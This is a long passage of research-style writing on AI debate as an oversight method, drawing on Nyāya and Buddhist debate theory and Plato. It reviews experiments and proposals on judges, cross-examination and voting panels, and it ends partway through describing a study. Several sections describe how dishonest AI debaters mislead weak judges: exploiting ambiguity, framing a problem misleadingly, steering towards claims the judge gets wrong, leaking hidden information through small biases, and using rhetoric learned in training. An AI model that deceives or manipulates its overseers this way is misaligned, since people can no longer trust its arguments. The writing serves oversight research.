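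Indian debaters were tempted by what AI debate researchers would call judge hacking. The *Carakasaṃhitā*, an early medical treatise, advises physicians on how to debate. According to Sasaki's *Dharmakīrti’s Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic*, it recommends using long, tangled sentences, ridicule and gestures against a weak opponent when the audience is ignorant.

In AI debate, the judge replaces the audience, which makes the rule of three statements harsher. A learned audience that cannot follow an argument has some reason to blame the speaker, but a weak judge may be lost because the subject is hard. If the judge still cannot follow an argument after three statements, that should mean only that the argument cannot support a verdict, not that its conclusion is false.

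Some of the other grounds would penalize honest debaters. A debater who gives more than one reason or example commits the fault of excess, yet an honest prover in prover-estimator debate may need many independent pieces of evidence. A debater who answers an objection by adding something to the original reason also loses. This rule would stop honest repairs to an argument as well as evasive ones.

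The list also gives each debater a motive to watch the other, because overlooking an opponent's fault is itself a ground of defeat. This suits a weak judge, who then only has to confirm the faults that debaters point out. The rule fails when a debater misses a fault, since the opponent who committed it is unlikely to point it out. According to Sudo's *Qualities of a Good Debater in the Ancient Indian Argumentation Theory*, the early commentator Vātsyāyana gave this task to the audience, who should point out the overlooked fault when someone asks who has lost.

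Udayana, who reformed the school's theory in the eleventh century, sorted the twenty-two grounds into four classes. In Sudo's translation, these are "what never happens", "what could happen but was never indicated", "what should be indicated" and "what belongs to the end of the debate". Sudo thinks Buddhist criticism probably forced Udayana to reorganise the theory.

The sorting separates faults that a debater should point out from faults that end the debate. Developers could draw a similar line, although this is an inference. They could require a proposer that writes an ambiguous sentence to correct it and carry on, but rule that a proposer that denies having made its original claim loses at once.

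### May a debater use tricks to defend the truth?

The Nyāya school allowed tricks in contests for victory. One was the quibble, a deliberate misreading of the other side's words. The Sanskrit word *nava* means both "new" and "nine", so when someone remarks that a physician has newly learnt his texts, the physician can reply that he has one text, not nine. He risks defeat because he alleges a fault that isn't there. But *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse* explains that a debater in a contest for victory could win with faulty moves if the opponent didn't catch them.

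The *Nyāya-sūtra* justifies these contests as a way to protect a settled truth, as a hedge of thorny branches protects sprouting seeds. Vātsyāyana added that a debater should enter them to defend knowledge and never for profit, honour or reputation.

Jayanta, the ninth-century Nyāya philosopher, illustrated the point with a story, which Sudo translates. A respected teacher is instructing his pupils in a hermitage when an arrogant visitor arrives and mocks the science of logic. The teacher cannot remember the proper proof. If he lets the visitor leave undefeated, his pupils will feel humiliated and think another sage has beaten their teacher, and others who hear of it will stop following the right path. Jayanta concludes that the teacher should silence the visitor, by cheating if necessary.

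The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti had rejected this reasoning two centuries earlier in his *Vādanyāya*. He argued that if protecting the truth justifies quibbles, it must also justify attacking the opponent with fingernails, slaps, weapons or fire. He held that only a correct proof, or the refutation of a false one, can protect a truth, and that a debater who has these doesn't need tricks. He also thought it wrong for educated people to seek profit or praise by disgracing others, since they should debate for other people's benefit.

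Dharmakīrti therefore reduced the twenty-two grounds to two. A defender is at fault for failing to state what proves the thesis, and a challenger for failing to point out a real fault. He also redefined victory, so that a defender wins by explaining the truth to others and a challenger wins by removing a misunderstanding.

Later Nyāya authors moved some way towards Dharmakīrti's position. Bhāsarvajña, in about the tenth century, kept the image of hostile debate as a hedge of thorns protecting seedlings, and compared Buddhists to the animals that would eat them. But he held that a wise person should enter a hostile contest only when provoked, without desire to win, and to benefit others, including the opponent. Sasaki thinks Bhāsarvajña took the idea of benefiting others from Dharmakīrti without acknowledging it.

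For AI debate, Dharmakīrti has the better argument. Jayanta's story works because he tells us in advance that the teacher is right. The judge of an AI debate doesn't know which debater is in the teacher's position, so a rule that allowed cheating for the truth would let both sides cheat. If verdicts also serve as training rewards, each win by trickery makes further trickery more likely.

But Jayanta was right to worry about how audiences react. They may treat silence as defeat, so an honest debater who cannot think of a reply in time may lose despite being right, even if tricks are banned.

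### Evasion and ambiguity in the physics debates

When Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues first let human debaters argue about physics in free text, even intelligent judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or call it badly specified and ask a new one. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. The debaters often repeated their most persuasive points in slightly different words.

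A subtler strategy was for the dishonest debater to speak first and break the problem down in a misleading way. Every statement they then made within that framework could be true. The honest debater had to challenge the framework itself, which was harder than refuting a false statement.

The team responded with recursive debate, which made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguity. The team gave a small example. Someone asserts that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and supports this with two claims:

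1. There are three primes between 0 and 5.
2. There are two primes between 5 and 10.

The dishonest debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the honest one challenges the first claim, and 5 and 7 if the honest one challenges the second. Each list is right if "between" includes both ends of the range, but the total counts 5 twice. Because the debate follows only one of the two claims, the judge may never see both lists.

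A dishonest debater can argue for a false conclusion Y from an ambiguous claim X. In one sense X is true but doesn't imply Y, and in the other it implies Y but is false. The debater uses whichever sense suits the current challenge. This happened in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, where "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air.

Barnes and Christiano's team rejected making ambiguity a ground of defeat. The debaters had only 250 characters to refer to concepts the judge didn't know, so even the honest one was inevitably ambiguous at times. Longer statements would help in easy cases, but some concepts take more explanation than a judge has time to read.

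### Cross-examination by an earlier copy

The team's remedy relies on the ability to copy AI systems. A debater may question a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later part of the debate, and quote the answer to the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and making it commit to whether a statement is true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, with language models, it is enough to run the same model again with the earlier messages of the debate removed.

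In the example of the primes, the honest debater asks a copy what "between 5 and 10" means before anyone has challenged either claim. The copy doesn't know which claim will be challenged, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning.

- The copy says that the range excludes 5 and includes 10. The only prime in it is 7, so the second claim is false and the honest debater attacks that.
- The copy says that the ranges include both ends. Both counts are then right, and the honest debater attacks the step of adding them together.
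- Different copies give different answers. The honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote. In theory, this questioning extends debate from problems in PSPACE to those in NEXP, which is probably a larger class. NEXP contains the problems for which a yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be far too long to write into a debate, but a debater whose copies must answer questions about it consistently has in effect committed to every line.

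Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that cross-examination also reduces the judge's work in doubly-efficient debate, because the judge checks only the place where the critic sees a mistake. For a written-out computation of T steps, the judge's work grows with log T, so a million-step computation takes only twice as much checking as a thousand-step one.

Aristotle had an older rule against ambiguity. In *Topics* VIII, he lets an answerer say when he doesn't understand a question. If the question is true in one sense and false in another, the answerer should distinguish the two senses and say which he accepts. He should do this immediately, because otherwise nobody can tell whether he noticed the ambiguity from the start. But an answerer who really missed it may still protest later that he meant the other sense.

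A dishonest answerer can make the same protest, and Aristotle's audience had no reliable way to tell the two apart. With AI debaters, the opponent can ask a copy of the answerer as it was when it gave the answer. Cross-examination therefore fills a gap in Aristotle's rule. (This comparison is an inference, and Barnes and Christiano's team does not mention Aristotle.)

The team found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Human debaters cannot forget what they have heard, so they needed a substitute. When a debater gave an answer the opponent hadn't expected, the two could return to the earlier round, settle the answer and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever.

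The team acknowledged other weaknesses. A copy may refuse to commit, for example by saying that a claim "is framed in the wrong way". The honest debater can quote the refusal if the opponent relies on that claim later, but a sufficiently evasive debater might avoid saying anything definite. The rules also reward a debater whose answers its opponent cannot predict but its own copies can. The team thought the resulting game had no stable solution, which could make training erratic.

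Honest debaters can contradict themselves as well. Two copies of an honest model may, by chance, give different answers to a sufficiently obscure question. The team told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and to decide against any debater they caught lying or misleading them. Under that rule, an honest debater could lose the whole debate because of one careless answer on a side issue.

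The 2018 proposal had a similar rule, that a debater caught in a lie should automatically lose. Michael and colleagues did not adopt it for their experiments with human debaters, partly because a judge cannot always settle whether someone has lied.

Even a debater who never says anything inaccurate can mislead. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a protocol with cross-examination in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities. The opponent can dispute any report that is too far from the truth, but not one with a small error. They prove that a debater can alter its reports slightly, keep the same chance of winning, and still give the judge information about something other than the question. The amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

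Holland and colleagues propose a further check for errors that persist over many rounds. Suppose the rules tolerate errors of up to two percentage points and a debater overstates each of 100 probabilities by one point. No single report breaks the rules. But honest errors would fall in both directions and mostly cancel out, so an average error of a full point reveals the bias. This check requires extra work from the judge and limits only one strategy. It would not catch a debater who misled the judge by selecting which exact truths to present, as in the misleading frameworks of the physics debates.

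### Which faults can a weak judge check?

Shah has a low opinion of the Nyāya list because he thinks fourteen of its twenty-two grounds have little or nothing to do with logic and reflect the "humdrum problems" of public debate. This may be an advantage for AI debate, because a judge who cannot follow the logic of a difficult subject may still notice that a debater has changed its claim or left a question unanswered.

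The next table separates what a program or a weak judge could check about each fault from what requires understanding the subject. This division is an inference, since nobody seems to have tested these grounds of defeat with AI judges.

| Fault | What a program or weak judge could check | What needs more understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Changed thesis | Whether the wording differs from the claim on record | Whether the new wording means something else |
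| Contradiction | Whether two quoted statements conflict | Whether the key words have the same sense in both |
| Dropped point | Whether every numbered objection has a reply | Whether the reply answers the objection |
| Failure to restate | Whether the other side accepts the restatement | Who is right if it refuses to accept it |
| Irrelevance | Very little | How the point bears on the question |
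| Fallacy | Steps written in a formal language | Whether a reason in ordinary language supports the claim |
| False allegation of a fault | Whether a supposedly failing input really fails | Objections that no simple test can settle |

Contradiction is the most promising ground of defeat, because cross-examination resolves much of the remaining difficulty. If a debater says that a word changed its meaning between two statements, the opponent can ask earlier copies of that debater what the word meant in each. The judge has to compare the answers but doesn't need to know which statement is true.

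A check for dropped points would have helped the judges of the physics debates, who lost track of the objections. A program could number the objections and keep each round open until every objection has a reply. However, the debater who avoided a question by asking a new one had technically replied. The program would make such a debater write something under the right number, but the judge would still have to recognise it as an evasion.

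Irrelevance is the hardest fault to judge. In the code debate, the critic's remark about the library version might have looked like a distraction from whether the change worked, but it decided the debate. To rule on relevance, a judge has to know how the parts of a problem fit together, and a weak judge lacks that knowledge. A debater who is losing an argument can also dismiss it as irrelevant. It would be safer to let the debaters argue about relevance than to make irrelevance an automatic ground of defeat.

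Fallacious reasons are nearly as difficult for the judge to identify. A judge who could reliably tell good reasons from bad ones in the subject would have less need for a debate.

### Winning on a technicality

Any list of faults lets debaters win by catching the other side in a fault unrelated to the question, instead of by showing that they are right. Training will probably favour whichever way is easier.

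The *Nyāya-sūtra* itself gives a warning by describing a six-step debate, which Prets (2003) reconstructs in *Parley, Reason and Rejoinder* using Vātsyāyana's commentary.

1. The defender argues that sound is not eternal, because an effort brings it about, as with a pot.
2. The challenger objects that this is inconclusive, because an effort might only reveal a sound that already existed.
3. The defender replies that the objection is equally inconclusive.
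4. The challenger replies that the same is true of the defender's reply.
5. The defender points out that the challenger has returned a charge without answering it, which is a ground of defeat.
6. The challenger points out that the defender did the same in step 3.

By the end, both debaters have committed a ground of defeat, and Vātsyāyana judged that neither position on sound was established. He also showed how the defender could have avoided this in step 3, by replying that if an effort only revealed the sound, something must have been hiding it before, and there is no sign of any such thing. That reply would have addressed the question instead of only charging the opponent with being "equally inconclusive".

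An early Buddhist manual, the *Upāyahṛdaya*, describes a very similar exchange and declares the challenger the winner, so the verdict in such a debate evidently depends more on the rulebook than on the arguments.

Suppose that 75 of 100 code changes used in training are correct. Under questioning, proposers reword their claim in 10% of the debates about correct changes and 30% of the debates about faulty ones. A judge who rejects every change whose proposer rewords its claim will then reject, on average, 7.5 correct changes and 7.5 faulty ones. This may still be worthwhile if approving a faulty change does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

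Now suppose that the proposers learn from their defeats and reword their claims in only 10% of debates, whether the change is correct or faulty. The judge would reject 7.5 correct changes and 2.5 faulty ones, the same proportions as among all the changes, so the fault would no longer help the judge distinguish correct changes from faulty ones. Meanwhile, critics would have learnt to ask questions that tempt proposers to reword their claims. A ground of defeat is useful evidence only if the side that is wrong commits the fault more often, and training may remove that difference.

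Dharmakīrti's definition of victory is one reply to this objection. In his system, a debater who commits a fault loses only if the other side has done its own job. Sasaki gives an example in which a defender states a correct proof, the challenger objects to a fault that isn't there, and the defender fails to answer. Neither side wins, because the challenger has exposed no real fault and the defender has left a misunderstanding in place. Under this rule, an honest debater who cannot think of a reply in time would not lose for silence alone.

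In AI debate, neither system would receive a reward in such a case. A critic would gain nothing by pointing out a slip in the proposer's wording unless the slip concealed a real fault in the code. The burden of proof can still decide whether the change is approved, even when neither system is rewarded.

A weakness of the reply is that the judge has to tell real faults from apparent ones. That is feasible if the critic supplies an input on which the program fails, but it was the main difficulty in the physics debates. Dharmakīrti's two grounds are harder to exploit than the Nyāya list because they depend on the truth of the matter, but this also makes them harder for a weak judge to apply.

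Second, a debater who expects to lose would prefer a draw. Barnes and Christiano's team already feared that dishonest debaters would delay or confuse a debate to avoid a decision, and a rule that allows for no winner would encourage this. Under the Nyāya list, a debater who breaks off on a pretext loses. Developers who follow Dharmakīrti would do well to keep that rule, and to treat refusing to answer or disowning a recorded claim in the same way. These faults prevent the judge from learning who is right, and a program could detect many of them from the record. Debaters could correct lesser faults, such as a repetition or an unclear word, without penalty.

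## Can a judge who knows less than the debaters decide fairly?

A rule against changing one's claim works only if someone applies it properly. In AI debate, the judge has to apply it, and the judge usually knows less than the debaters. Plato has Socrates argue that such a person shouldn't preside over a debate.

In the *Protagoras* (337–338), Socrates and the sophist Protagoras quarrel about whether to argue in short answers or long speeches. Hippias, another sophist, proposes that they choose an umpire to keep the speeches to a moderate length. Socrates replies that any umpire would be either worse than the debaters, equal to them, or better than them.

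- It would be wrong for an inferior to preside over his betters.
- An equal would do the same as the debaters, so he would be superfluous.
- They could not find anyone wiser than Protagoras, and it would insult him to pretend that they had.

Socrates suggests that the whole company preside together instead. The designers of AI debate accept that they cannot find a superior judge, since they would hardly need a debate if they had one. They therefore have to show that an inferior judge can decide fairly.

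### Is checking easier than producing?

For some tasks, judging a debate takes less ability than taking part in one, although Socrates assumes that both take the same ability. For example, multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) A and B takes much more work than testing whether a matrix C is their product. To test C, the judge picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. If the judge repeats the test five times with a new random list each time, a wrong C passes every test with probability at most (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Zhang and colleagues use this test, called Freivalds' check, as an example of how a person with limited time can check a stronger system.

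A human judge may also make mistakes. If a judge carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a correct product is guaranteed only about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) of passing five checks and about an 82% chance of passing ten. More checks protect against false claims but reject more true ones.

Most questions have no test as efficient as this. Zhang and colleagues also discuss an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks exactly one. The organiser would have to check 48 of them, chosen at random, to have at least a 95% chance of finding the fault. A critic who knows which requirement fails can name it, and the organiser then has to check only that one. This extension is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues' procedure has no critic. Debate can therefore make tedious checking easy, provided that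 the critic can find the fault.

The experiments of Elasky and colleagues also count against Socrates, because a judge who could solve few of the logic puzzles gained much more from debate than one who could solve most of the coding problems. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different, but a judge evidently doesn't need to be good at solving a problem to benefit from a debate about it.

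Socrates may still be right about very weak judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a capability threshold that a judge must exceed before debate improves on consultancy. A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of other models' answers. The best judges were right 92% to 97% of the time on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on a test of common sense, even though they had the reference answers.

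Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped much less when the judge was the same size as the debaters, which gives Socrates some support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites similar findings by Kenton and colleagues that debate could make a judge less accurate if the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model. It tentatively concludes that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large.

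But an equal may have something the debaters lack, which is indifference to who wins. Indian writers on debate made much of this.

### How the Indian audience became a panel of judges

The early Indian manuals mention an audience, the *pariṣad*, or "those who are sitting around". Sudo traces how this audience became a panel of judges. Buddhist writers gave judges an important role in deciding who had won. Uddyotakara, a Nyāya commentator of about the fifth century, used a new word for them, *prāśnika*, or "inquirer". He held that a hostile debate between people seeking profit, honour or fame needed judges, but a friendly discussion between a teacher and a pupil did not.

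Later Nyāya authors explained that debaters who want the truth don't seek honour and already have all the qualities of a judge. Vācaspatimiśra, in about the tenth century, added that judges who happened to turn up at a friendly discussion didn't need to be sent away.

This is a good answer to Socrates' point about equals. An equal judge would be superfluous if both debaters wanted only the truth. AI debate rewards its debaters for winning, so by Uddyotakara's test it needs a judge. (Neither Sudo nor the researchers on AI debate draw this comparison.)

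Udayana gave the judges five duties:

1. decide the procedure and style of the debate;
2. decide the order in which the debaters speak;
3. assess the merits and faults of both debaters;
4. make the loser aware of the defeat;
5. explain the result to the public.

Varadarāja, writing in about 1150, required that both debaters accept the judges. The judges had to know the essentials of both sides' doctrines, be free from passion and hatred, and be able to understand, remember and explain what others said. There had to be at least three judges, and an odd number of them.

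Debates had a president as well as judges. In Jayanta's account the president appointed the judges, while Varadarāja required both the debaters and the judges to accept the president. Later authors describe the president as someone like a king, who could honour a debater. Varadarāja also mentions a clerk. Sudo thinks the Nyāya school borrowed some of these terms from the law courts.

Hippias wanted an umpire only for the first kind of duty, procedure. Timing a speech takes no special wisdom, and a computer program could set the order of speakers and enforce word limits. Developers could divide the other work similarly, so that the training process takes the president's place and hands out rewards while a separate model or person assesses the arguments. A judge's lack of knowledge does the most harm in the third duty, because only that one requires evaluating what the debaters say.

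### What debate did for 507 human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested judges with mistaken beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements on each. One mistaken belief can lead to another. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

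Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements. Each had three turns of at most 100 words and didn't know what the judge believed. The 507 participants were spread over five conditions, and about half in each condition began with a false belief about the general topic. In the main condition, participants picked a statement and gave their confidence, read a debate, and then answered again.

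Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. After the debate, another group answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests that they had changed their minds about the topic as a whole, although the result was not significantly better than chance.

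This is encouraging because the judges were ordinary people, far less knowledgeable than the debaters, and many of them started out wrong. But 57.6% is a modest score when guessing would give 50%. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

More confident judgments were more likely to be correct, but not likely enough to meet a strict standard of proof. Carro's team kept only the judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were 27.6% of the total. Of these, 75% were correct, which is too low for a developer who needs a 90% chance of being right.

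### Mixed results for AI judges

The same debates had very different effects on AI judges. The table shows the accuracy of six models that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

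Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Most of these models already knew the facts, so the results provide little evidence about judges who know less than the debaters.

To imitate judges with mistaken beliefs, Carro's team instructed the models to hold a true or a false view of the general topic. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4, the accuracy of judges given the false view fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. However, the team also told the models both to answer from their assigned perspective and to change their minds if they met strong enough reasons, so a model that kept the false view may have been following instructions rather than failing to understand the arguments.

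Human judges did better than the models in this study, but the comparison isn't fair because the people really held their false beliefs, while the models were role-playing.

### Do more judges help?

Varadarāja's requirement of at least three judges has a mathematical justification. If each judge is right with probability p, and the judges make their mistakes independently, a majority of three is right with probability

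p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Adding judges makes a majority verdict more reliable only if each judge is right more than half the time. If the judges decide independently and each is right with probability 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.784 for three judges and 0.874 for seven. If each is right with probability 0.4, those figures fall to 0.352 and 0.290.

Carro's team calculated how groups of their human judges would have voted. A simple majority would have been right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant.

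Most of this improvement probably came from the debate rather than the voting. In the pooled data the team used to form the groups, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after debate. Simple voting raised that by about one percentage point, and weighted voting by about four. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 72 groups. If that was the sample size, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple vote.

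In another condition, small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. These results give some support to Socrates' proposal that everyone preside together, but the company would judge better by voting than by discussing the debate.

The AI panels had three or seven members, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The majority held the true view on half the panels and the false view on the other half, so panels whose members kept their assigned views would score about 50%. With three judges, scores rose from 50.5% before debate to 53.8% after it under simple voting, and from 52.5% to 55.3% under weighted voting. Neither gain was significant, and panels of seven did no better.

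Forcing the copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels that began with a correct majority often abandoned the correct answer during discussion. Even without a forced consensus, judges in the minority tended to yield to the majority, and on the three-judge panels they gave up a correct answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%).

Panels that mixed models and assigned personalities did better. On mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy significantly, from 58.3% to 64.3%. But these panels had scored 61.3% before reading the debate, so debate and discussion together added only about three points. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the different models from that of the different personalities.

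### Panels that make the same mistakes

An odd number of judges prevents ties, but it doesn't help if all the judges are wrong about the same things. According to Sudo, the thirteenth-century philosopher Madhva allowed either a single judge or an odd number, and required them to be free from passion and hatred and proficient in all sciences. He also required every judge to be devoted to the god Viṣṇu, because he thought all virtuous people were, so judges chosen by his rules could share the same errors.

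Indian philosophers often debated the existence of God and the eternity of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures. If a follower of Madhva debated a Buddhist on such a question, every member of his panel would start on the same side. Adding more devotees would make the verdict look more authoritative without making it fairer. Under Varadarāja's rule that both debaters must accept the judges, the Buddhist could have refused such a panel.

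AI models can share errors in much the same way, since their developers train them on similar material. Laddha and colleagues formed every possible jury of three from their five best judges. If three judges were each right 89% of the time and their mistakes were independent, their majority would be right about 97% of the time. But the juries improved accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, so the judges must have made mostly the same mistakes.

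*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found an even closer overlap. In 82 of 83 cases where a specialised decision model called Jev was confidently wrong, the middle verdict of three large language models was the same wrong answer. No panel reliably did better than its best single member. Some of the answers counted as errors may have been right, since four models agreeing against a label could mean that the label is faulty. Either way, agreement between the models was poor evidence that they had matched the label.

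Panels cope better with one bad judge than with an error most judges share. *RoPoLL* shows that a single corrupted judge can distort the plain average of a panel's scores without limit, and proposes a way of combining scores that works even if almost half the judges are corrupt. But no method of combining verdicts can recover the truth if most of the judges share an error and nothing identifies the ones who don't.

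### Debaters who look for the judge's errors

Shared errors matter more when debaters are trained to win, because they then have a reason to look for these errors rather than coming across them only by chance. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* draws on a theoretical work on this problem, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

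Suppose a recursive debate could end at any of 10,000 small claims, and the judge is always wrong about 100 of them and right about the rest. The judge is 99% accurate on claims picked at random, but a dishonest debater who has learnt which 100 claims the judge gets wrong can steer the debate towards one of them every time. Adding a second judge helps only if that judge gets different claims wrong.

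According to Carro's team, Voudouris and colleagues predict that a majority vote will preserve any error most of the judges share, even on a larger panel. The panels of Claude Sonnet 4 behaved this way. But the experiment tested only part of the theory, because its debaters defended assigned statements and weren't trained against the judges. It also measured the judges' average error rate, while Voudouris and colleagues are more concerned with the worst claims a hostile debater could reach.

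*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, suggests changing the debate itself. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that picks out at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, and whenever the debate consults the judge on one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument would survive errors in any such fraction of the judge's answers.

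Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so the protocol uses a saved copy of Bob instead. The copy says whether it rejects a given question and then forgets that it was asked, as in cross-examination. The protocol also tests the copy on sample questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many.

This would protect the verdict from judge errors that nobody has located, but it would also let Bob defeat some honest arguments. If ε is 1% and there are 10,000 equally likely questions, Bob can reject 100 of them. If Alice's honest argument depends on ten questions, Bob could reject all ten and she would lose. A reader of the proposal made a similar objection. As with prover-estimator debate, a true claim needs a lot of independent support to win.

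It is also unclear which questions should count when measuring ε. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters might ask strange ones that nearly all fall within that 1%. Developers would also struggle to estimate ε on questions whose answers nobody knows. They could compare the judge's answers with those of a team of experts who had more time, but only where such experts exist.

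### Which qualifications can a weak judge have?

**Impartiality** is partly achievable. Developers can ensure that the judge has no stake in the result, hide which system wrote which argument, and show the arguments in both orders. However, Zhang and colleagues note that language models acting as judges tend to favour answers because of their position or length, or because they wrote the answers themselves. A copy of one debater would therefore be a poor choice of judge, even if it gained nothing from the verdict. A human judge free from passion and hatred could still have individual prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots, which *Cognitive Science*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, lists among the sources of systematic error.

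Requiring both sides to accept the judges mattered in human debates because it gave the loser a reason to respect the verdict. AI debaters don't need such a reason, but the rule could still remove biased judges. For example, developers could nominate five judges and let each debater reject one. This would have excluded some of Madhva's panel. But a dishonest debater might reject the most competent judge. It would be safer to test the judges before the debate on cases with known answers, and developers could use the debaters' objections to help choose those cases.

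The required number of judges is easy to provide, but the evidence suggests choosing judges who make different mistakes and having them vote separately, rather than adding more copies of one model.

A weak judge cannot have **mastery of both doctrines**, because AI debate exists for questions the judge has not mastered. The best substitute is for a critic to reduce the dispute to something the judge can check, and for the judge to check it. If the debate never reaches such a point, even a perfectly impartial judge has no good basis for a verdict. Socrates' objection then stands, and the burden of proof should decide the outcome.

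Varadarāja's demand that judges understand and remember what others say is more modest, but even good human judges fail to meet it. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the debates they got wrong, and misread the question in 17%. More expertise wouldn't necessarily have prevented these mistakes. A modern equivalent of Varadarāja's clerk might have prevented them by listing each side's claims and asking the judge to restate them before voting.

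### Should the judge ask questions?

The word *prāśnika* suggests that Indian judges asked questions. In Vācaspatimiśra's example, when one debater accuses the other of trickery, the judges may ask what kind of trick it is. A judge can ask this without knowing the subject, and a debater who has made an empty accusation will find it hard to answer.

In the interactive version of debate that Khan and colleagues used, the judge may ask clarifying questions after each round. These can help the judge follow the arguments, but a clear answer may still be false. Zhang and colleagues therefore count only passed checks as evidence, not answers to clarifying questions. For example, a debater asked to explain how a function handles leap years could give a plausible but false account, whereas if the judge asks what the function returns for 29 February 2028, the judge can test the answer by running it.

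Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult science and general-knowledge problems. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. In two further tests, the questioner rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model was told to defend.

Letting the judge ask questions is a poor substitute for giving the expert an opponent. In the consultancies that Carro's team ran, the judge could question the single expert, but human judges still didn't become more accurate. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, with no assigned beliefs, fell significantly after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. A judge who knows little about a subject may not know what to ask, whereas an opponent who has found a fault can tell the judge where to look.

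Questions can also reveal what the judge believes. A debater who learns that the judge doubts a point can adapt its argument to the judge instead of to the evidence. In earlier experiments, Carro and colleagues found that models often switch to the side they expect a judge to favour. Developers could reduce this risk by having the judge ask both debaters the same question, without letting either see the other's answer, and by allowing only questions whose answers the judge can check.

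## Can a judge be protected from manipulation?

Debaters can learn a judge's weaknesses without questioning it, because training that rewards wins reinforces whatever has worked on that judge before, including tricks nobody planned. A judge that copes well with ordinary debaters may therefore do badly against debaters trained on its verdicts.

### Accidental and learned persuasion

Any debater will sometimes persuade a judge of something false by accident, and training can teach it to do so as a strategy. For example, a proposer may mistake a faulty program for a correct one and explain it so fluently that the judge misses the fault.

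Suppose a judge approves 20% of wrong solutions when the explanation is plain and 40% when it is full of technical terms. An untrained proposer uses the technical style for one wrong solution in twenty, so the judge approves 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 40% = 21% of its wrong solutions. Because training rewards every approval, the proposer uses the technical style more often, and the share of wrong solutions approved rises towards 40%. The judge's error rate can therefore become nearly twice what developers measured before training, even though the judge hasn't changed.

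Researchers have studied this danger in two ways. Some add a manipulation to a debate and measure how far it moves the judge. Others train debaters to win and look at what the debaters learn.

### Rhetoric in 68 detective debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues deliberately introduced the manipulations. They had language models debate four short detective stories, with one debater accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. Both debaters described the case, then argued, then replied. The judges had not read the stories.

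The team then rewrote one side's arguments and replies to exploit one of four weaknesses: anchoring (giving too much weight to what comes first), trust in jargon, failure to notice fallacies, and a preference for longer answers. They did this for both the correct and the incorrect side, to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being correct. Each of the four stories had one plain debate and two versions of each rewritten debate, for a total of 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

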